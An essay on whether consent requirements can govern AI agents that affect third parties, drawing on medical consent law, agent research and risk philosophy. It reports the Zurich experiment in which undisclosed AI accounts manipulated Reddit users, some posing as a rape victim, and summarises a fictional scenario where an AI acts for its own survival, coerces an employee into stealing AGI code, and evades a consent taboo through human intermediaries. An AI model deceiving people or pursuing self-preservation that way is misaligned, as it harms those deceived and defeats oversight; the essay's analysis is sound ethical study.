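# Whether consent requirements can constrain AI agents that act on third parties

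## What consent is and what a consent rule for AI agents would require

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as an email account, a web browser or a payment service, to carry out a task in several steps without a person approving each one. The user is the person or organisation that gives the agent its task and access. Agents already send messages, change bookings and edit shared records. These actions affect third parties, meaning anyone other than the user and the company that provides the agent, and most of these people never agreed to them. Under a consent rule, an agent could act only if the affected third parties agreed. Whether such a rule is coherent depends on what consent is and what it can do, and the fullest working account of consent comes from medicine and research on human subjects.

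### What consent does

A surgeon who cuts into a patient without permission wrongs her, even if the same cut would have been treatment had she agreed. Treatment that a patient has not authorised may also amount to battery, the unlawful touching of another person, as the D.C. Circuit, a US federal appeals court, noted in *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972). In *The Moral Magic of Consent* (1996), the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd likened the power of consent to magic because a person can, with a nod, remove a barrier to someone else's action. According to *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, competent adults can, by consenting, permit acts that would otherwise violate their rights.

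According to Nir Eyal's *Informed Consent*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person consents to another's doing something to her under a certain description. The description limits what she permits, so a patient who agrees to an examination of her knee has not agreed to an operation on it.

People can also consent only to what is theirs to permit. The legal philosopher Michelle Madden Dempsey argues that valid consent changes the moral quality of an act so that it no longer wrongs the consenting person. It does not remove any wrong to someone else. A farmer can let a driver cross her own field, but not her neighbor's. This is the most important feature of consent for AI agents, because the user's permission is often the only permission an agent has.

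Eyal's description of consent also poses a problem for these rules because it treats the act as something done *to* the person who consents. Much of what an agent does affects third parties without fitting that description. If an agent books the last table at a restaurant, the next caller is worse off, but nobody has done anything to her in the way a surgeon does something to a patient. People who disagree about consent rules for agents disagree largely about whether consent is relevant to such cases.

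### The elements of informed consent and where they came from

Informed consent is voluntary permission from a person who has capacity and who has received and understood the information that matters to the choice. It has five elements:

- disclosure: whoever wants the permission explains what the act involves, its risks and the alternatives;
- understanding: the other person grasps what she has heard;
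- voluntariness: she decides without coercion, such as a threat of harm, and without undue influence, such as an excessive reward;
- capacity: she is able to understand, weigh and communicate this particular decision;
- a decision that she can withdraw.

The encyclopedia entry *Informed Consent* gives a longer list from the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, who distinguish deciding in favour of a plan from authorising someone to carry it out. This distinction is easy to overlook when software collects replies. A guest who writes that a new date suits her has stated a preference but may not have authorised anything.

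American courts developed the disclosure element case by case. They once considered little more than whether the patient had agreed to the procedure. The legal scholar Jay Katz, in a passage reproduced in the LSU Law Center's *Informed Consent*, dated the change to the California Court of Appeal's 1957 decision in *Salgo v. Leland Stanford etc. Bd. Trustees*. Martin Salgo, aged 55, had entered Stanford's hospital with a suspected blockage of the aorta. Doctors injected a contrast medium into the artery to X-ray it, and he woke the next morning with his legs permanently paralysed. His doctors admitted that they had not explained the procedure's details or possible dangers. A jury awarded him $250,000, which the trial court reduced to $213,355.

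The appeal court reversed that judgment because the trial judge had wrongly told the jury to infer negligence from the events themselves, but its guidance for the retrial had a lasting influence. The court wrote that a physician is liable for withholding facts that a patient needs for "an intelligent consent", and may not play down known dangers to get the patient to agree. It then allowed physicians some discretion in discussing risk with a frightened patient, so long as this was consistent with "the full disclosure of facts necessary to an informed consent". The court did not explain how a physician could use this discretion and still disclose fully.

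In *Canterbury*, the D.C. Circuit held that a doctor must disclose a risk when a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to consider it significant in deciding about treatment. Jerry Canterbury's surgeon, William Spence, had removed part of a vertebra without mentioning a risk of paralysis that he later put at about one percent. The day after the operation Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he was paralysed from the waist down. Spence testified that telling patients about so slight a risk was bad practice because it might deter them from surgery they needed. The court answered that the choice belonged to the patient. It refused to measure disclosure by what doctors customarily say, because that would let the profession decide how much patients may know. It also rejected literally "full" disclosure as "prohibitive and unrealistic". It made exceptions,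 including one for emergencies in which the patient cannot answer.

After abuses that included the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left poor Black men with syphilis untreated, a US national commission set out principles for research on human subjects in the Belmont Report (1979). The commission derived consent from respect for persons, required researchers to tell subjects they may withdraw at any time, and allowed others to give permission for people who lack capacity. It found malpractice law's reasonable-person standard insufficient for research, because subjects accept risk for other people's benefit and so may want to know considerably more than patients who accept it for their own care. It proposed the stricter standard of a "reasonable volunteer" instead.

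Third parties to an agent's task are more like research subjects than patients. A surgeon operates for the patient's benefit, but an agent that cancels a third party's booking is usually working for someone else. If the commission's reasoning is sound, the agent would owe third parties a fuller explanation than a doctor owes a patient, although it may have only their addresses from a contact list.

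Philosophers disagree about how much understanding valid consent requires. Eyal reports that many participants in medical trials misjudge the risks or don't understand that they might receive a placebo, even after a plain explanation. Some philosophers conclude that these people have not validly consented, while others hold that a fair opportunity to understand is enough. For an AI agent, a clear message and an honest reply would satisfy the more lenient view, but the stricter view would also require some evidence that the person who replied had understood the message.

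### Why agents raise the question

In a hospital, the adult who signs the consent form is normally the patient. With an AI agent, the person who gives permission and the person affected can be different. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source agent that works across WhatsApp, Slack, Telegram and other channels. In one example, a user asks it to summarise recent conversations and draw up a to-do list, after which it may schedule meetings and send follow-up messages. Each conversation included at least one other person, and the user's request is no evidence of what that person would accept.

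Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, give further cases, such as a booking agent that cancels another passenger's travel or a workplace agent that sends a message in an employee's name. They examined 63 public documents about agents, 46 of them research papers. Effects on third parties were clearly visible in 30 documents, but a way to contest an action was clearly visible in only one. A single coder did most of the coding, on a sample chosen for its technical detail, so the figures describe what researchers and developers write down and cannot show how deployed agents behave. Shi and DiFranzo conclude that the delegating user's consent does not settle whether an action that affects another person is legitimate.

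The usual concepts offer limited help. Riedl and Desai observe in *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) that computer science models a relation between two parties, the agent and whoever gives it an objective. The law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, adds a third party and protects that party mainly by holding the person behind the agent responsible. But this third party is typically someone who deals with the agent, such as a merchant who takes its order. Many people affected by an AI agent never deal with it, and *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) leaves open whose consent should govern what happens to them. The same paper also raises a problem with withdrawing consent. Ordinary consent covers one action and then ends, but an agent's task can set off a cascade of smaller actions across several services, so a withdrawal halfway through may not reach all of them.

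The EU's AI Act requires that people be told when they are interacting with an AI system. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) interprets this duty as extending beyond the user to people who receive an agent's email or see its posts. Informing these third parties still leaves the decision with the user, whereas a consent requirement would let them veto the agent's action.

### Four candidate rules

The most permissive answer is that **the user's consent suffices**. An agent may do whatever its user permits, provided the user could rightfully do it himself. *Delegation Rights* (2026) gives the reasoning behind this view. An agent acts as a proxy inside the user's own accounts, all its authority comes from the user, and the only question is whether users may have a machine do what they may do by hand. The paper is about disputes between users and online platforms, but its argument extends to other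 people. If a man may write to his relatives, so may his agent. The view assumes that delegation makes no difference to the people the agent deals with, but it might, since someone content for a relative to read her letter could object to software reading it. The view also gives no answer where the user's own right is unclear, because the agent can have no more authority than the user has.

Under the **strict consent rule**, an agent may not affect a person unless that person has agreed to the effect beforehand. Language from research ethics supports this rule. The Nuremberg Code, which followed the trial of Nazi doctors, called the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential", and the Belmont commission wanted subjects to choose "what shall or shall not happen to them". The strict consent rule extends this demand from research subjects to everyone an agent affects, however slightly.

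The **limited consent rule** requires consent only for some kinds of effect, such as using a person or entering what is theirs to control. In Eyal's example, a doctor who examines a man's testicles for cancer without his permission commits a serious wrong, though a doctor who checks a mole on his cheek for cancer from across the desk may commit none. The two examinations might matter equally to the man's health, but they differ in where the doctor has intruded. Applying this rule to AI agents would require defining what counts as intrusion into a mailbox, an account or a calendar.

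**Collective permission** is authorisation given for a group by its law, its representatives or a vote, in place of each member's consent. Governments change traffic regulations without asking every citizen, even though the changes affect how many people die on the roads, and Eyal notes that hardly anyone thinks they must ask. A company or a family might authorise an agent in a similar way. Whether that permission is enough would depend largely on who belongs to the group and which matters it may decide for its members. A person can accept collective permission for some effects and insist on individual consent for others.

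### An invented case: the family reunion

In an invented case, a man asks his AI agent to move a family reunion of 40 guests to another Saturday. He gives it access to his calendar and contacts, and to a mailbox that several relatives share for planning. The agent would take five steps.

| Step | Who is affected | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Read the shared mailbox | A cousin | One message mentions her illness, which she had told only a few relatives about |
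| Cancel the hall | An aunt | The booking is in her name, and she loses her deposit |
| Message all the guests | The 40 guests | They have to rearrange their own plans |
| Book the hall for the new date | A local choir | The choir wanted that Saturday but had not yet booked it |
| Rearrange a car | A grandfather with dementia | He travels at a different hour, with a driver he does not know |

If the user's consent suffices, the agent may write to the guests and take the free Saturday, because the man could do both himself. It is less clear whether the agent may cancel the hall. The man is able to cancel because the booking confirmation is in the shared mailbox, but the booking is his aunt's. Shi and DiFranzo similarly write that access to a shared calendar does not imply authority to cancel another person's meeting.

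The strict consent rule would require the agent to get advance agreement from the cousin, the aunt, every guest, the grandfather or someone entitled to speak for him, and the choir. If the choir alone refused, the reunion could not be moved. The limited consent rule applies most easily to the cousin's message and the aunt's booking, which are theirs to control, and it gives the choir no veto over a date it never reserved. Its implications for the grandfather's journey are less clear. Under collective permission, the family could vote on the new date and bind the relatives who dislike it. The family could not vote on the choir's behalf, and it is doubtful that it could vote to give software access to the cousin's medical news.

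While the agent is working through the guest list, a message arrives from a guest who lives alone. It breaks off after a few words about dizziness and the kitchen floor, and she does not answer the reply. The agent has her address and could call an ambulance, but that would mean sharing what she wrote and sending strangers to her home. The consent that would count is hers, and she may be unable to give it.

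## The case for asking everyone an agent affects

Under the strict consent rule, a choir could stop a family from moving its reunion to a Saturday that the choir had never booked. That looks excessive, so supporters of the rule have to justify it. They can start with the claim that a user cannot give away what belongs to someone else, which few people dispute. They then have to show that a rule with exceptions would be worse.

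### One member's permission and the rest of the group

One person can switch on an agent that affects many others, which Jin and colleagues call "asymmetric consent". In their example, an employee connects OpenClaw to her team's shared workspace and asks it to summarise discussions, pick out tasks and draft follow-up messages. She is allowed to read everything in the workspace, so the agent stays within her permissions. But her colleagues may not know that software is collecting their comments and working out their schedules and working relationships. The settings control what the agent can access but don't show what the team has agreed to.

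OpenClaw can store what it reads and use it in later tasks for other purposes. This weakens the objection that the employee could have read the same messages and taken notes without anyone expecting her to ask first. Jin and colleagues describe a laboratory whose members share one agent. A student asks it to remember that he will be away on Friday afternoon for a medical appointment. When another student later asks who is free on Friday, the agent may draw on the first student's private information to answer, though neither student has done anything improper. Jin and colleagues constructed these examples from OpenClaw's design and documentation, so they show what the software can do, but not how often this happens.

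Borges and Gill (2026), in *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold*, describe Liv, a personal agent that Leonardo Borges, an engineer, built with OpenClaw and gave its own name, profile picture and phone number. Over two months he ran it in nine group chats with fifteen to twenty friends. In one group he asked each member by name whether they were comfortable with it, but in others he added it without asking. One woman agreed to Liv's presence, later posted a photo of her baby, and was hurt when Liv did not react to it.

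She did not know what else had happened to the photo. Liv processed every message and image in the chat and could keep what it extracted in memory files that only Borges controlled. Nobody had explained this to the group. Borges and Gill conclude that consenting to an agent's presence is different from consenting to let it process what people say. They suggest that using private chatbots had given the group the wrong expectations, because a chatbot's memory normally belongs to the person talking to it. They note that OpenAI kept personal memory out of group chats when it added ChatGPT to them.

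The mother had agreed to an AI in the chat, but not to the storage of her messages and pictures. A rule that required only the group's acceptance of the agent would count her as consenting, while the strict consent rule would not, because it requires agreement to the effect itself.

Borges and Gill had the same problem in their own research. Twelve friends had agreed to fill in a questionnaire, but not to have their chat messages analyzed. Before submitting the paper, the researchers asked the thirteen people whose messages they had used for consent to the analysis, and all thirteen agreed. Asking again is therefore feasible, at least among a few friends. The study is weak evidence of how people in general feel about such agents, since Borges built Liv, coded all the data himself and sells a commercial version. The distinction between presence and processing is better supported because it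 depends on how the software handles messages.

These cases count heavily against the view that the user's consent is enough. They do not yet establish the strict rule, because the colleagues and the mother plausibly had a right to control the messages and the photo. Someone could accept everything so far and still deny the choir a veto.

### Wrongs without harm

An experiment by researchers at the University of Zurich shows what is wrong with requiring consent only for harmful effects, which is a natural way to narrow the rule. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People there post an opinion for others to argue against and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. The researchers used deltas to measure how persuasive the AI was.

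Their draft report, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), sets out the design. Software assigned each post at random to one of three conditions:

- generic: the language models saw only the post;
- personalised: another model first read up to 100 of the poster's earlier posts and comments, and inferred gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation;
- community-aligned: a model trained on comments that had previously earned deltas wrote the reply.

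For each post, the system generated 16 replies, and a language model chose among them in a knockout tournament. A semi-automated account then posted the winner after a delay, typically about 15 minutes. The researchers say one of them reviewed every comment for harmful content.

The researchers commented on 1,061 posts and analysed 478, after discarding those that were later deleted. Personalised comments earned a delta 18% of the time, generic ones 17% and community-aligned ones 9%, compared with 3% for human commenters. The profiling, the most intrusive part of the experiment, made no clear difference. The accounts posted 1,783 comments in all, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

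The researchers did not ask the posters or the forum's moderators beforehand. They told the moderators in March 2025, and the moderators told everyone else in April. *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), the moderators' announcement, says that the forum banned undisclosed AI content and that they would have refused permission. Some of the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The ethics commission had authorised "values based arguments", and the moderators also objected that the researchers had switched to personalised ones without consulting it again.

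Accounts of the ethics review differ. The draft report says the university's ethics committee approved the study. In a press report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, a university spokesperson said the committee had called the project exceptionally challenging and had advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice was not binding, and the researchers followed neither part.

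The moderators complained to the university and asked it to apologise, advise against publication and require researchers to get moderators' permission in future. The university replied that the project had produced important insights and that the risks were "minimal". It gave the principal investigator a formal warning and promised stricter review, including coordination with online communities, but said the commission had no legal power to prevent publication. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that, after the case became public, the researchers apologised, said they would not publish and permanently stopped using the data. Reddit removed the accounts and said it was considering legal action.

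Some researchers dispute that the experiment was harmless. The information scientist Casey Fiesler, quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), said that it was not low-risk and had caused harm. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, feared that users would stop trusting that they were talking to people. Even if the university was right about the risks, users lost the choice of whether to take part in an experiment, and whether to discuss rape with software posing as a survivor. A woman who asked for arguments against her opinion would have lost that choice even if she got a good argument, changed her mind and never learned where it came from, though she might be better off.

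The researchers defended themselves by saying that "none of the comments advocate for harmful positions", according to another report in the AI Incident Database. That addresses harm, but the moderators also complained that nobody had asked permission. A patient's recovery does not excuse a surgeon who operated without permission. The posters had invited people to change their minds, but this does not help the researchers' defence, because the forum's rules excluded undisclosed AI.

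A supporter of the limited consent rule could agree with all this and say that the researchers wronged the posters by using them as research subjects. For the strict rule, it matters more who assessed the effect. The researchers and their university judged the risks to be minimal, and both had an interest in the results. Somebody has to apply any exemption for harmless or trivial effects, and with an AI agent that will usually be the user or the agent itself. Users have an interest in getting their tasks done. Agents may judge badly. Jin and colleagues cite a small audit in which OpenClaw produced an unsafe outcome in every test where its user's intention was ambiguous. An agent that misreads its own user is unlikely to do better with strangers. The strict rule leaves the assessment to the person affected instead.

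This is the best argument for the strict rule, but it shows only that people are poor judges of what matters to others. The rule also requires that people have a right to veto whatever matters to them, which the argument does not establish. The choir, for example, may care a great deal about that Saturday without having a right to it.

The experiment also suggests that individual consent may not be enough. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), which studied the comments after they were released, points out that research rules built around individual consent may miss a community's norms and the harms it suffers as a whole. Even if every poster had agreed in private, other users would still have been arguing with undisclosed software. If bystanders, the people a study puts at risk without enrolling them, are the moral equals of participants, then those users had a claim to be asked too.

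### Consent as a working principle for machines

In *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, the computer scientist Munindar Singh (2022) proposes that designers build agents around consent, though even people who accept the arguments above may doubt that software could act on them. In his example, Alice's photo-sharing agent is about to post a picture of her with some friends. The post affects their privacy too, so the agent should make sure that they also consent. In general, he writes, "any party affected adversely, or potentially so, must consent", though he presents this as an ideal.

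Singh's principle is a little narrower than the strict consent rule because it leaves out people an action can only benefit. In practice, the word "potentially" means that the principle still covers most of them, since an agent can rarely be sure that its action will leave nobody worse off.

He chooses consent for practical as well as moral reasons. He thinks inflexible constraints cannot be effective in complex settings, so agents have to govern one another as they act. Consent offers a way to do that, since Alice's agent does not need a theory of how much privacy matters if it can ask her friends.

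Their answer counts only if it is valid. Singh adapts three standards that the philosopher Jürgen Habermas used for judging communication into nine conditions for validity. The last column of the table shows how they apply to one of Alice's friends.

| Standard | Singh's conditions | What the agent would need to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | An observable act, free will, true beliefs | The friend said yes without pressure and knew who would see the picture |
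| Subjective | Capacity, intention, attention | He was fit to decide, meant to agree and had paid attention to the request |
| Practical | Legal requirements, no subjugation, honesty | He was old enough, was not under Alice's power and had not received misleading information |

Singh acknowledges that much is missing. He found that AI research treated consent only as an input, with no way for an agent to represent or reason about it. The usual method in computing is "notice and choice", in which a company discloses what it will do with people's data and asks them to agree. People accept because the terms are complicated and they cannot negotiate them. Courts mostly decide afterwards whether someone had consented, but an agent has to know whose consent it needs before it acts. Designers would also need ways to specify what each person has the power to permit and to verify that agents respect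 a refusal.

In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Singh adds that an agent would need an extensive conversation with the person to check some of the conditions, because a sensor or a direct question would not be enough. This was a serious technical obstacle in 2022 but is much less of one now. Liv, for example, phoned a restaurant, corrected a hostess who had misheard the name, and confirmed a booking in three minutes.

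Fluent conversation still does not reveal whether a friend feels free to refuse Alice. Formal consent protocols, which standardise how software requests and records agreement, can make consent observable but do not ensure that people give it freely. Long conversations also burden the people being questioned. A guest who could read about a new reunion date in ten seconds might not welcome questions about whether she understands it. Singh wants a method that is explicit without being tedious, but his paper does not supply one.

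### A fictional taboo on general AI

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) is a collection of stories in which AI leads to the death of all or almost all humans. In one story, a society has adopted something very close to the strict consent rule, but the rule breaks down and humanity dies out. Critch and Tsimerman are not proposing the rule, and they say they have avoided presenting any solutions. The story is useful here because it states the rule clearly and suggests how people might get around it.

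In the story, companies start selling artificial general intelligence (AGI) in late 2026, with systems that outperform humans in all essential economic work. Many people feel threatened, and a strong taboo emerges against an autonomous AGI doing anything that affects a person who has not consented to that effect in advance. The AGI may not operate robots in public or post on social media by itself. It may suggest actions to a human who approves them and takes responsibility, or act freely in closed settings where it affects only people who have consented.

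The taboo's first weakness is that it exempts narrow AI, meaning systems built for a limited range of tasks. These systems drive cars on public roads and publish films on social media without anyone's consent. The boundary between narrow AI and AGI is a matter of judgement, and some companies secretly pass off AGI as narrow AI. The collapse begins with an exempt social media AI that obtains robots from a robotics company to entertain its viewers. Later it starts to act for its own survival and uses a robot to bribe and frighten an employee of an AGI company into stealing the AGI's code.

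This is mainly a flaw in the drafting. People should be asked because an action affects them, and a pedestrian is equally affected whether the car that hits her runs on narrow or general AI. The exemption depends on what kind of system is acting, which tells us little about what it does to people. In the Zurich experiment, researchers used general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, only to write forum comments. A company could describe the same arrangement as a narrow persuasion tool and claim the exemption.

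Without the exemption, driverless cars would need the agreement of everyone they might hit or delay, and a social media company would need it from everyone its recommendations affected. The imagined society presumably exempted narrow AI because it wanted to keep such services. The exemption is badly drafted, but the principle is so broad that it creates pressure for one.

The second weakness is that people carry out the AI's instructions. Companies in the story build "AGI facilities" that only consenting people may enter or communicate with. The AGI runs businesses by sending instructions to human employees, who have agreed to receive them. The employees then do things outside the facility that the AGI may not do itself, and many of them realise that robots could do the same work if the law allowed it. Everyone in contact with the AGI has consented, but its decisions also affect its businesses'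 customers, competitors and neighbours, who have not.

Better drafting could close part of this gap. The taboo lets a human approve an AGI's suggestion and take responsibility for it. A stricter version could require that the human understand the suggestion and be able to reject it, which would exclude employees who merely follow orders but would not help third parties. The Zurich researchers say they checked every comment before it went out, so their experiment had a human in the loop, but the posters still had no say. An approver gives the public someone to hold responsible but, like the user, cannot consent for the people affected.

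A consistent version of the strict rule would therefore have to cover what an AI brings about through people. This is a problem in principle, because the rule would then govern human conduct. A man who thought of moving the reunion himself could book the free Saturday without asking the choir, but he would need the choir's consent if his agent had suggested the date.

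## The objection that universal consent would forbid ordinary action

If the strict consent rule has to govern people as well as software, people must be able to live by it. Philosophers have doubted since the 1970s that they could, though they usually discuss a narrower claim, that everyone has a right not to be put at risk of harm without consenting. Nearly everything people do carries some risk to somebody, so this right would seem to forbid nearly everything, which philosophers call the paralysis problem. The problem is worse for the strict rule, which covers all effects on third parties and not only risks of harm.

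### From Nozick's question to the paralysis problem

*Towards a Risk-sensitive Account of Moral Rights*, a Stockholm University research project description, credits Robert Nozick with the first discussion of risk within a theory of moral rights. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick treats a person's rights as a boundary that others may not cross without permission. He asks why a society should not prohibit every crossing that the victim has not agreed to in advance.

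People sometimes cross boundaries by accident. If every accident were punished, nobody could be sure that good intentions would keep them safe from punishment. Prior consent may also be impossible, because nobody can reach the victim or tell whom the act will hurt. In other cases consent is possible but very difficult to get. Nozick imagines a man who has taken a vow of silence for six months in a monastery, and the only way to reach him is to persuade him to cut his stay short.

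The objection is stronger if people must also consent to risks. Nozick asks how likely a rights-violating harm must be before imposing the risk of it also violates a person's rights, and he finds no principled answer. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, gives the example of a man making toast. His toaster might start a fire that kills his neighbour, though the chance is perhaps one in billions. If she has a right against any risk she has not accepted, he needs her permission to make toast.

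### Unanimity among many people

Each person gives or refuses consent separately, so a rule that requires it from everyone requires unanimity. Steel (2026) points out in *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* that if bystanders to a medical trial had the same protection as participants, researchers would need consent from everyone the trial affected, including people who found it harder to park near the study site. Any of them could stop the research by refusing or by withdrawing consent later.

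The chance of unanimous consent falls quickly as the number of people grows. If each person independently refuses 2% of the time, the chance that all of them agree is 0.98 raised to the power of the number of people. The table also shows a refusal rate of 0.1%.

| People asked | Chance that all agree, 2% refusal rate | Chance that all agree, 0.1% refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 99% |
| 40 | 45% | 96% |
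| 200 | under 2% | 82% |
| 1,000 | almost zero | 37% |

Relatives talk to one another, so their answers are not independent. If the 40 reunion guests always decided alike, the chance that they would all consent would be 98%. But some guests might agree only to avoid being the one who spoils the plan, which would make their consent less voluntary. A 2% refusal rate is also probably too low for an agent that writes to strangers, because under the strict rule a person who never replies has not consented.

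A supporter of the rule can accept all this. Steel notes that where research requires a participant's consent, researchers may not enrol someone who refuses, whatever the study's social value and even if the refusal ends the study. A family that cannot get 40 people to agree to a new date can keep the old one. The arithmetic shows that following the strict rule means giving up a lot, but the same is true of some other moral rules.

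### Conflicting vetoes

Steel's main objection does not depend on numbers. He imagines living in a flat above a neighbour's. He must either drive out, which very slightly raises the risk that a pedestrian will die, or stay in, which very slightly raises the risk that his floor will collapse and kill the neighbour. If the pedestrian and the neighbour each have a veto and both use it, everything he can do is forbidden.

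This problem is different from a rule being too demanding. People can obey a demanding rule by giving up things such as driving, research or reunions. Steel cannot obey this one by giving up driving, because his neighbour objects to his staying at home. His case also differs from that of a man who has promised his car to two friends for the same evening. That man cannot keep both promises, but he could have made only one. Steel has done nothing wrong beforehand that would explain why he now has no permissible option. A veto is supposed to settle whether an act may go ahead, and the two people at risk here cannot both have one.

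An essay on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians makes a similar point about self-ownership, the view that people have full property rights in their own bodies. On a strict reading, a passing stranger violates those rights if his sounds or smells reach someone who has not agreed to them. The essay calls this reading self-defeating because nobody could comply with it. Some philosophers reject the reading as too demanding, but the essay objects that this description suggests people could comply if they tried harder.

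Supporters of a strict rule for AI agents can make a reply that Steel cannot. A person always has to be somewhere, but an agent can decline a task, and by doing nothing it seems to affect nobody. This reply fails once the agent has acted. Suppose all 40 guests agree to the new Saturday and the agent moves the reunion. A sister then withdraws her consent because the new date clashes with an exam, and she asks for the old date back. A brother refuses because he has bought a nonrefundable train ticket. Whether the agent keeps the new date or restores the old one, one of them objects.

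The rule could require consent only for new actions, and then the agent would have to leave the changed date alone. But the brother would get his way only because the agent had already made the change when his sister objected. An agent with a standing job, such as renewing the family's bookings every year, would face this problem regularly, because people come to depend on what it does. The strict rule is therefore incoherent as a general principle about what people owe one another, and limiting it to AI agents makes it coherent only where they can safely do nothing.

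### Asking is also an act

To find out whether the choir minds, the agent has to send it a message. The message takes up somebody's time and reveals the family's plans, so under the strict rule the agent needs the agreement of the people it affects before sending it. Asking for that agreement takes another message, which needs agreement of its own, so the agent can never send the first one. Nozick's list of difficult negotiations includes one with a victim who could communicate only after a brain operation, which would plainly need his consent too.

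The obvious fix is to exempt requests for consent. This exception is narrow and easy to state, so this regress is a less serious problem than the conflict of vetoes. But the strict rule still needs an exception, and some requests are intrusive. To ask the cousin whether it may read about her illness, the agent must already know that there is something to read. If it asks in the shared mailbox, it also tells the other relatives about the illness.

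### Ignoring small or abnormal risks

Most people would say that a man may make toast without asking because the risk is tiny. The simplest way to permit ordinary action is therefore to set a threshold below which risks need no consent, and research ethics uses thresholds of this kind. Nozick considers a rule under which an action violates rights if the probability of a harm multiplied by its size reaches a fixed value. He objects that the natural-rights tradition has no such minimum for harms that are certain, since it holds that stealing even a penny or a pin violates the owner's rights. It is hard to see why a small expected loss should be exempt if a small certain one is not.

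Smith adds two problems. In the first, a man puts one bullet into one of 100,000 revolvers, picks a revolver at random, spins the cylinder, points it at a sleeping neighbour and pulls the trigger. With enough revolvers, the risk falls below any threshold and below the risk from making toast. Yet he has no right to do it, and a passer-by may use force to stop him.

The other problem concerns risks spread over many people. A man can dump a toxic chemical either in a pond, where it has a one in a thousand chance of harming his only neighbour, or in a river, where it has a one in a million chance of harming each of a million people downstream. If the threshold lies between those figures, only dumping it in the pond violates anyone's rights. But if the risks along the river are independent, the chance that at least one person is harmed is nearly two in three.

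Smith instead measures risk by how abnormal the harm would be. A harm is abnormal to the extent that it would need a special explanation. If a toaster killed the neighbour, people would ask about faulty wiring or a gas leak. If the man with the revolver killed her, her death would need no such explanation, because the bullet had to be in some chamber. Smith argues that people have a right not to be exposed by others to harms that would be a fairly normal result of the action. This distinguishes making toast from playing roulette, however many revolvers there are. It also resolves the river case, because if harm to somebody downstream would be normal, so would harm to at least one particular person there.

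Smith accepts an unwelcome consequence of the account. If fences and trespass laws kept people away from the river, an injury there would need explaining, and dumping the chemical could then be better than using the pond even if the chance of hurting someone remained nearly two in three. The account also needs its own threshold for abnormality, and Smith offers only a tentative explanation of why abnormality should matter to rights, suggesting that people are less than fully responsible for harm that results from circumstances outside their awareness and control.

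There is a larger gap for the strict consent rule. Smith discusses injury and death, but agents mostly cause inconvenience, which is often entirely normal. Steel's neighbours will hear him walking about, and that needs no special explanation. Guests will have to rearrange their plans if a reunion moves. If these normal effects also required consent, every guest would have a veto again.

It is also not obvious which of an agent's mistakes are abnormal. A human assistant who cancelled the wrong booking might need to explain how it happened. But if OpenClaw's failures with ambiguous instructions are typical of agents, a user who gives a vague instruction is closer to the man with the revolver than to the man with the toaster.

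### Compensation in place of consent

Another approach lets people act without asking for consent if they compensate those affected. Nozick sets out three ways to treat a risky act. A society can prohibit it, permit it if the actor compensates those whose boundaries he actually crosses, or permit it if he compensates everyone he exposes to the risk. Compensating everyone exposed may be fairest, but working out what each person was owed and paying it would be enormously expensive. Compensating only the people harmed is much more manageable.

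The philosopher David McCarthy, whose view Smith discusses, defends the right against risk in a related way. He holds that every imposed risk infringes a right, but that a good enough reason can outweigh the infringement, much as a dying man may take a drug from someone else's stockpile without permission. On his view, the right is weaker when the harm is smaller or less likely. Smith replies that this makes rights too easy to override, because a wish for toast would be enough.

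Requiring compensation for each infringement would make the right matter more, but it creates a dilemma. If people must pay for every risk they impose, a driver owes something to each pedestrian he passes. He cannot identify them all or calculate what he owes, so he may not drive, and ordinary action is forbidden again. If he must pay only when he hits someone, he can drive, but the man with 100,000 revolvers also owes nothing as long as the gun doesn't fire. People are then owed compensation for harm but have no right against the risk itself.

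Money also has limits as a remedy, since a pedestrian who is killed cannot receive it. The philosopher Madeleine Hayenhjelm argues in *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* that it is wrong to impose a risk of harm beyond what anyone could realistically repair. This would rule out some acts however much the person responsible was willing to pay. Warren (2026) points out in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State* that Nozick seems to think an offer of compensation prevents a rights violation even when the other person refuses it. A view that starts from consent ought to give weight to that refusal.

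Nozick did not regard payment as a general substitute for permission. Allowing people to cross boundaries and pay afterwards would use others as means and leave them worrying about what might happen to them. It would also let the person who crossed the boundary keep benefits that the two parties might have divided by bargaining. He would allow crossings with compensation only where prior consent is impossible or very costly to obtain, and he would forbid even some of those.

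### What each person could reasonably reject

Contractualism, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's moral theory, holds that an act is wrong if it would be disallowed by any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. The theory starts from neither vetoes nor payments. People may object only on their own behalf, so a million slight discomforts do not add up to a reason to kill one man. An objection fails if every alternative would burden somebody else much more.

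This avoids the conflict between Steel's pedestrian and his neighbour. Contractualists would compare the burden of letting people drive with the burden of making them stay at home, and permit whichever option faces the weaker objection. If the objections are equally strong, either option would presumably be acceptable. Some course of action remains open because contractualists weigh objections by their strength, whereas a veto blocks an action however weak the objection behind it.

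Contractualists disagree about when to measure the burden. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, explains the dispute with the case of Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies. He loses an arm when debris falls from a plane. Ten million people live under flight paths without benefiting from air travel, and each has a one in a million chance of such an injury.

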